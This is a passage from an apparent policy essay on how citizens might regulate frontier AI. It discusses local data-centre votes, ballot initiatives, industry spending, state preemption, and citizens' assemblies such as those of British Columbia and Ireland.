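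These binding rules cover land and electricity, not how a developer tests or releases a model. A company that can't build in Urbana can train the same model elsewhere. If enough places refused data centres, computing power might become scarce enough to slow the industry, but a few dozen towns can't do that. National Law Review expects owners of existing data centres to benefit, because they will face less competition and may charge higher rents.

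Cities would also struggle to adopt safety rules for the models themselves, and SB 53 already stops California's cities from setting their own rules on catastrophic risk.

The results show that the side with more money can lose badly. The campaign group Data Center Resistance estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The group has a reason to exaggerate, but even at 10 to 1 the companies would have far outspent their opponents, and they lost almost everywhere. Residents already had strong views about their electricity bills that advertisements couldn't easily change.

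### Spending, drafting and preemption

Advertising should work better against a frontier safety initiative, because few voters have an opinion about computing thresholds or who should choose an auditor. In *The Populist Paradox* (1999), a study of state initiatives, the political scientist Elisabeth Gerber found that business groups were much better at defeating measures than at passing their own. Unsure voters tend to vote no, so opponents only have to raise doubts.

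Companies sometimes pass their own ballot measures. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent $200 million on California's Proposition 22, which exempted them from a law that would have given their drivers full employment benefits. Amending it requires a seven-eighths vote in each house of the legislature. Rules that protect a good initiative from being weakened by legislators can therefore also prevent them from fixing one that an industry wrote for itself.

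Technical detail is another problem because voters can only accept or reject a text that its sponsors finished months earlier. If an initiative covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a new method produced equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, the initiative wouldn't cover those models until somebody amended it. The sponsors could avoid this problem by writing the duty and the penalty into the initiative and letting an agency set the thresholds. The agency would face the same lobbying as any other, though the legislature couldn't easily abolish it.

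The biggest limit on ballot initiatives is where they are available. The United States has no national initiative, so voters can't bypass Congress. Of the three states with frontier safety laws, only California could strengthen its law by initiative. New York doesn't allow statewide initiatives, and Illinois allows them only for changes to the structure and procedures of its legislature. Congress could preempt a California initiative, as it could a law passed by the state's legislature.

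### Choosing lawmakers by lot

Unlike legislators, voters don't need campaign donations, but most will give an initiative only a few minutes' thought. A citizens' assembly gives a small group of people months to study an issue. Organisers choose the members by lot, usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and region. The members question experts and campaigners, discuss the issue and vote on recommendations.

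Choosing the members of a citizens' assembly at random removes several of the channels through which an industry influences legislators. Members never run for office, so they need no donors, and a company can't cultivate them for years beforehand because nobody knows who they will be. Random selection also prevents a president or dominant party from packing the assembly, as happened with some bodies set up to write constitutions. But people can decline to take part, so those who accept may be more interested in politics than the average voter.

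The Canadian province of British Columbia used a citizens' assembly for a decision about how to elect legislators, in which the legislators themselves had an obvious stake. In 1996 the province's Liberal Party won more votes than its main rival but fewer seats. Its leader, Gordon Campbell, promised a citizens' assembly on electoral reform. He kept the promise after winning the 2001 election, although the existing system had given his party 77 of the 79 seats for about 58% of the vote.

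The 2004 assembly had 160 members and a chair. Organisers drew one man and one woman from each district, and added two Indigenous members. The members spent most of a year studying electoral systems, holding public hearings and debating. They voted 146 to 7 to recommend a system in which voters rank candidates in districts that each elect several legislators. Such a system usually brings parties' share of seats closer to their share of votes.

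In the referendum of May 2005, 57.7% of voters supported the proposal, and it won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts. It still failed because the government had set a threshold of 60%. Four years earlier, almost the same share of the vote had given Campbell's party nearly every seat. The threshold shows how an elected government can give a question to an impartial body and keep control of what happens next. It doesn't prove self-dealing, since the government chose it before the assembly made its recommendation and many places require more than a simple majority to change basic political rules. When the province voted again in 2009, only 39% supported the proposal.

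### Deliberation on AI

Public deliberations on AI have so far been advisory. In October 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a "deliberative poll" on AI, sponsored by Meta, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing papers and time to question experts, and then survey them again to see what changed. In 2024, during its presidency of the EU Council, Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected people for three weekends to discuss what Europe should do about AI.

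Majorities thought it was acceptable for chatbots to behave like humans, or to use a person's past conversations to improve their answers, if users knew about it. These results have little bearing on frontier safety because Meta chose to ask how chatbots should behave. A company that sponsors an assembly doesn't need to influence its members if it can choose a question whose answers won't burden it much.

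An assembly on frontier safety would also depend on experts, many of whom work for developers. It would be better suited to deciding how much risk the public should accept than to writing tests. SB 1047, for example, did not specify how large a risk had to be to count as "unreasonable". Engineers can help estimate the chance that a model will cause a disaster, but they have no special authority to decide whether other people should have to bear that risk. An assembly could recommend a limit, and an agency could work out how to test for it.

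Somebody would still have to turn a citizens' assembly's recommendation into law. After an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion, parliament called a referendum, which passed in 2018 with 66% of the vote, and then changed the law. The assembly helped politicians act on a question many of them had avoided for decades. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", but then rejected some and weakened others.

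In California, a sponsor could bypass a reluctant legislature by putting an assembly's proposal on the ballot as an initiative. Oregon has instead used randomly selected panels to review initiatives already headed for the ballot. In several elections since 2010, about two dozen voters have spent several days examining an initiative and written a statement for the official voters' guide, including the strongest arguments on each side. A similar panel could inform voters about an AI measure without funding from developers or campaigners.
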